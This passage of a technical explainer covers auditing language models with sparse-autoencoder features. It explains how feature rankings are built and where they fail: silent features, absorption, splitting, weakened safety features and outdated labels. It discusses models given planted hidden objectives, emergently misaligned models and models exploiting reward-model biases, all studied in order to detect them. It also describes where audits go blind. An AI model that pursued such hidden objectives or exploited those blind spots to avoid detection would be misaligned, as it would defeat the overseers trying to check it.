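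A high rank still carries some information. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, steered Gemma 2 2B with the top 100 features from several contrast-based rankings. They then kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150. Some of the 32 random draws beat the original top 100, so exact position was a poor guide to usefulness within that range. Over longer ranges, lower-ranked features were usually less aligned with a direction that a trained classifier had found for the behaviour.

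A few low-ranked features were exceptions. Liu and colleagues attribute these to feature splitting, where a dictionary divides one concept among several similar features and only some of them score highly. Replacing part of the top 100 with close neighbours of the best features helped slightly in most tests. An auditor could look up the nearest neighbours of any promising feature, whatever their rank.

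### Ranking by attribution

Steering every feature in a dictionary would take too long, but an auditor can estimate all their effects at once. Let $L$ measure how strongly the model favours the behaviour, such as the log-probability of a misaligned reply minus that of a harmless one. Removing feature $i$ at token $t$ subtracts $f_{i,t}\,W_{\text{dec},i}$ from the model's vector. For small changes, the resulting fall in $L$ is approximately

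$$\text{attribution}_i = \sum_t f_{i,t}\; W_{\text{dec},i} \cdot \nabla_{x_t} L$$

The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} L$ describes how $L$ responds to small changes in the vector at token $t$. One forward and one backward pass per reply are enough to compute every feature's attribution, which is its activation multiplied by the change in $L$ per unit of activation. If a feature fires at 8.0 on one token and $L$ changes by 0.01 per unit, its attribution is 0.08. A feature that fires at 2.0 with a rate of 0.5 has an attribution of 1.0, so it ranks above the first feature even though its activation is lower.

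OpenAI has tried ranking features by attribution as an alternative to comparing activations before and after fine-tuning. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) applies this method to misaligned replies. The method needs only one model, so it suits an auditor who has no untuned version for comparison. OpenAI had also found causal features earlier by comparing activations, but only after steering with a long list of candidates.

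Ranking features by attribution instead of activation can change the conclusion as well as the list. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, found some overlap in the features a model used across languages when it ranked them by how often they fired, but much less when it ranked them by attribution. Features that responded more selectively to spatial concepts also contributed more to the model's spatial predictions, so activation was still related to effect.

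Attribution also has limitations. It assumes that the output changes linearly with a feature's activation, but Qwen's disclaimers became rarer whether the researchers amplified or suppressed feature 26221. It can give low scores to redundant features, because removing any one of them changes little. A feature that makes the model write a cue word can score highly if $L$ depends on that word. The auditor also has to choose $L$, which usually requires already having an example of the bad behaviour.

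## What these rankings systematically miss

Steering and permutation tests can't recover a feature that the ranking left off the shortlist. Density cut-offs are meant to remove some dense and rare features, but rankings also miss features that nobody meant to exclude.

### Behaviour that the prompts never trigger

If a feature doesn't fire on any token the auditor reads, the sum, mean and maximum of its activations are all zero. The other scores are also zero, because a density penalty multiplies that zero by a weight, a contrast subtracts zero from zero, and attribution multiplies the gradient by an activation of zero. The auditor could drop the activation from the attribution formula and rank features by what they would do if they fired, but a feature for lying would then score much the same in an honest model as in a dishonest one.

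Silent features can make up most of a dictionary. Even on the 44 prompts that tend to bring out emergent misalignment, Vetter and colleagues found that only 7% to 27% of features changed their average activation, depending on the model and layer. A feature that fires even occasionally would almost certainly change a little, so the rest probably never fired on these prompts.

If a behaviour appears on a share $p$ of prompts, the chance that $n$ random prompts all miss it is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 1%, a set of 50 prompts misses the behaviour about 60% of the time, and reducing that to 5% takes about 300 prompts. No realistic number of ordinary prompts would trigger a behaviour that depends on a secret password.

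The auditing-game replication avoided this problem by using prompts from the model's own training data. To measure how often the model exploited ten of its biases, Sheshadri and colleagues generated 100 prompts per bias, each giving the model a clear opportunity to exploit it. An auditor who doesn't know about the biases can't write such prompts. Even the right prompt may fail if the model refuses to answer. The taboo model, for example, refused without representing its secret word.

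The remedy is to run more prompts, and more varied ones. An auditor can also pick features with worrying labels and use the methods in *ContextBench* to write text that activates them. If an ordinary-looking question activates one, the model's reply is worth reading. This second approach only helps with features whose labels give some reason for suspicion.

### Concepts the dictionary lacks

Sometimes a behaviour occurs during the audit but no feature corresponds to it. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge*, some words of the encoded instruction were missed for this reason. A per-token dictionary may also have no feature for a property of a whole reply, such as being wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, warns that failing to find a clean feature doesn't prove that the model lacks the concept, because the layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or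 training text may be wrong.

Audits of fine-tuned models often reuse a dictionary made for an earlier version of the model. OpenAI chose to do this when it studied emergent misalignment, training its dictionary on the base model underlying GPT-4o because it hypothesized that the relevant features had formed during pre-training. That assumption is reasonable for a villainous persona, since pre-training text contains many villains. It is less safe for something that only fine-tuning introduced, such as enthusiasm for a fictional brand.

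Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted an objective of exactly this kind. Their method looks for whatever a dictionary built from other models can't explain:

1. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features, the atlas, on four open models at once. Its encoder reads all four models' vectors for the same text, and each model has its own decoder.
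2. They took a fifth model that the atlas had never seen and planted an objective in it by training a small set of extra weights.
3. Using neutral text, they fitted a linear decoder $D_\star$ that predicts the fifth model's vectors from the atlas's features.
4. They collected transcripts that show the objective and control transcripts that don't. On both, they subtracted the prediction from the model's real vectors and trained a second dictionary, of 4,096 features, on the remainder.
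5. They ranked the second dictionary's features by the difference in mean activation between the two sets of transcripts.

If $z(x)$ holds the atlas's activations and $h_\star(x)$ is the fifth model's vector, the remainder is

$$r_\star(x) = h_\star(x) - D_\star\, z(x)$$

The four reference models don't have the objective, and $D_\star$ wasn't trained on text that shows it, so the objective should end up mostly in $r_\star$.

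Wu and Che audited Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each with an atlas that excluded that model. The three planted objectives were promoting a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and slipping in praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs (three random seeds per model), the top-ranked feature concerned the planted objective, whichever of the three it was. For the dessert, the passages that most activated this feature included "signature mousse cakes".

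Subtracting the directions of the top six features during generation cut the objective's rate from 100% to zero. Subtracting them only while the model read the prompt had no effect, even at four times the strength. Wu and Che caution that the intervention can make answers generic, which would also remove the objective.

On Mistral, they compared the method with an ordinary SAE for the audited model and with a crosscoder that covers both that model and Llama 3.1 8B. All three ranked features by the same difference in mean activation.

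| Method | Training for each audit | Average rank of the best objective-related feature | Median activation ratio, objective to control, of the top six features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |
| Atlas and second dictionary | 52,622 tokens for the decoder, 360 transcripts for the dictionary | **1** | 8.5 |

Wu and Che correctly say that the alternatives failed to recover the objective as the top-ranked feature. But both dictionaries contained a relevant feature, and on average it would have made a top-20 shortlist. Features about something else ranked above it, and they separated the two sets of transcripts at least as sharply. So the comparison is better evidence that other features crowd out relevant ones than that the dictionaries lack them. Wu and Che's explanation also concerns crowding. The atlas captures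 common vocabulary and chat formatting, which then can't take up places in the second dictionary.

Another possible explanation is that the second dictionary learned from the audit transcripts themselves. In the Mistral dessert experiment, 9,991 of its 17,056 training tokens came from transcripts that show the objective. The alternatives trained on 400 million tokens, nearly all of which must have been other text, and had only 4,096 features to cover it. A small ordinary SAE trained on the same few hundred transcripts might also have ranked the objective first, but the comparison doesn't include one.

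The objectives are very simple. Each has its own vocabulary and appears in every audit transcript but in no control transcript, so counting words would probably reveal it. The ranking also needs control prompts to compare with the audit prompts, and an auditor who doesn't know what to look for would struggle to write either set.

Wu and Che also tried the method on the ordinary Qwen model, with nothing planted. The second dictionary contained a cluster of features about emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting public order ahead of individual rights. Suppressing the cluster reduced refusals on politically sensitive prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing of social issues from 100% to 42%. Answers to unrelated questions were essentially unchanged. Nobody knows the right answer for a model like this, so the result shows only that the method can find features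 that influence its behaviour.

This method also misses behaviors that all the reference models share. If all four flatter their users, the atlas will already account for flattery, and the second dictionary won't learn any features for it.

### Concepts divided among several features

Rankings score each feature separately, so they undervalue a concept that the dictionary splits across several features. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, which may split into features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none for punctuation in general. Suppose a single flattery feature would rise by 1.0 between two conditions and rank tenth. If the dictionary instead has five features for different kinds of flattery, each might rise by only 0.2, and all five could miss the shortlist.

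Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature does exist. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) show in *A is for Absorption* that such a feature can fire on most examples of its concept but go silent wherever a more specific feature takes over. Training rewards this because it lowers total activation. Suppose a token's vector contains two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short". Two separate features need a total activation of 2 to reconstruct them, while one feature pointing along their sum needs only $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, and reconstructs them equally well. Since "short" always starts with S, the dictionary can use the combined feature every time the word appears.

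"A is for Absorption" reports an example from a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 fires on most words that start with S but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085's direction is only about a fifth as similar to the direction of a classifier trained to recognise words starting with S as feature 6510's is, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it supplies about the same amount of the "starts with S" concept. Deleting feature 1085 affected the model's answer about the first letter far more than deleting any other feature. Removing the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction beforehand eliminated this effect.

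Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their measure probably understates the problem, because it counts only cases where one feature takes over completely. They tested spelling rather than behaviour, but they warn that features for bias or deception could be unreliable for the same reason. In an audit, a deception feature might fail to activate on lies about medicine because a medical feature carries that information, and the shortlist would then contain a feature that appears to be only about medicine.

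The specific concept can also be the one that disappears. *HiPACE* (2026) considers a family of concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, and works out when a dictionary does better to keep only a shared direction for fruit. If $k$ members of the family are active at once and each adds something of size $\alpha$ to the shared part, the shared direction is cheaper once the sparsity penalty exceeds

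$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With two active members, the threshold falls from 2 to 0.18 when $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.3. A behaviour that differs only slightly from its family is therefore the most likely to lose its own feature. An auditor might see a feature for politics but none for a slant towards one government.

Small changes of context can also switch features off. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added up to five adjectives before the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel". Typically, 20% to 60% of the features that had been active on the noun became inactive, and more were lost as they added adjectives. If features simply added up, "yellow shovel" would keep the features for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow".

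Absorption doesn't seem to be the main reason, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which are designed to reduce it, showed broadly similar losses. In the middle layers of the smallest Gemma 3 model, about 60% of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The experiments cover only adjectives and nouns, but they suggest that matched prompts are less well matched than they look. Changing a user's profession could switch off many features unrelated to flattery, as well as the relevant one.

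An auditor can recover some of these losses by reading several layers. Bolik and colleagues did so by applying one layer's dictionary to the vectors of earlier layers. Auditors of Llama 3.3 70B, which has a public dictionary for only one layer, could try the same, though the dictionary will be less accurate on earlier layers.

For absorption, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends training a linear classifier for the concept and looking for text on which the classifier responds strongly but the feature doesn't. If another active feature points partly in the classifier's direction, it has probably absorbed the concept. An auditor can build this into the ranking. If $v$ is the classifier's direction and $\bar f_i$ is a feature's average activation, the score

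$$c_i = \bar f_i\,\big(W_{\text{dec},i} \cdot v\big)$$

measures how much of the concept each feature supplies. On "short", feature 1085 would rank first. But training the classifier takes labelled examples, so the auditor must already have a behaviour in mind.

Without a target, the auditor can group features with similar directions and rank the groups by their combined scores. This could put the five kinds of flattery in one group, but it would probably miss feature 1085, because most of that feature's direction represents the word "short". A different dictionary might divide the concept more helpfully. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace how one feature's activity is distributed among another dictionary's features. New designs such as *Tree SAE* (2026) are meant to learn general and specific features together.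 Chanin and colleagues' results suggest that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity won't be enough.

### Features whose activation falls

Fine-tuning can make a model misbehave by weakening a feature that suppressed the misbehavior. A list of the features whose activation increased most leaves out such a feature, which is why Wang and colleagues' ranking missed the assistant persona feature that OpenAI later found.

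Vetter and colleagues listed both increases and decreases, and found features for responding to a crisis among the decreases. They amplified some of the weakened safety features in misaligned models, which reduced misalignment about as well as suppressing features that cause it. Looking only at increases can leave an auditor without a working fix, because suppressing a feature that causes misalignment when amplified doesn't always cure it. In Qwen and Gemma 2, suppressing the strongest such features failed to restore good behaviour across all three kinds of fine-tuning data.

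*BLOCK-EM* (2026), which aims to prevent emergent misalignment during training, also selects the features that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened the most. Listing strengthened and weakened features separately is safer than sorting them together by the size of the change. Activations can't go below zero, so a feature can't fall by more than its original average, but it can rise by any amount. If a crisis-response feature averages 0.02 because few prompts involve a crisis, losing it completely changes the average by only 0.02, which would rank far below many trivial increases. Sorting the weakened features by the fraction of activation lost would put that feature near the top. This list needs a minimum starting activation to exclude features that barely fired before fine-tuning.

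When a feature's activation falls, a more specific feature may have absorbed the concept, so the model hasn't necessarily lost it. Checking which features rose on the same tokens can help show whether this happened.

An auditor without the original model can't measure a fall in a feature's activation, because a feature that training silenced looks the same as one that never mattered. An atlas could help. Wu and Che suggest using a set of trusted models as the reference and looking for safety features that are active on the audit prompts but have weak directions in the audited model's decoder. Such a feature could mean that a safeguard is missing or altered. They didn't test this on a model known to lack a safeguard.

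### Features with misleading labels

A feature can reach the shortlist and still be discarded because of its label. Feature 30277, for example, marks bias exploitation in the replication's model, but its usual label would probably concern chemistry. A person looking for a hidden objective could easily skip it, and so could a language model told to keep only relevant features. This is an inference from Sheshadri and colleagues' description, as they didn't test whether an auditor working from the label would have discarded the feature.

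The risk arises because labels usually describe the original model. Fine-tuning can attach an existing feature to a new behaviour without changing the dictionary or the label. Feature 30277 was a good candidate for this because it already responded to several unrelated subjects.

Vetter and colleagues' results are more encouraging about labels. They steered each model with features chosen by label and with 50 random features. The features chosen by label were about 21 percentage points more likely to produce misaligned answers at least 5% of the time. But these models had already learned the concepts of jailbreaks and sarcasm before fine-tuning, so the old labels still fit. A sample of 50 could also easily miss a single repurposed feature with an irrelevant label.

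A label can also make an important feature look irrelevant. OpenAI's assistant persona feature activates most strongly on the assistant tag, so a hasty labeller could have described it as formatting.

An auditor who has the original model can check whether a label is out of date by running the same text through both models and comparing where the feature fires:

$$\rho_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x^{\text{tuned}})\, f_i(x^{\text{untuned}})\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x^{\text{tuned}})^2\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(x^{\text{untuned}})^2\big]}}$$

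Suvorikova and colleagues use this measure to compare features from two dictionaries, but it works equally well for comparing one feature across two models. A value near 1 means the feature fires on the same tokens in both models, in about the same proportions. A low value means the old label may no longer apply. The text used for the comparison should include replies from the audited model, because a feature could keep its old meaning on web pages but have a new one in conversation.

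Without the original model, the auditor can write new labels from the audited model's replies. A shortlist of 50 features with 20 passages each comes to 1,000 passages, which a language model can read with little compute. A new label for feature 30277 might still be vague, because its passages have little in common, but it probably wouldn't refer to chemistry.
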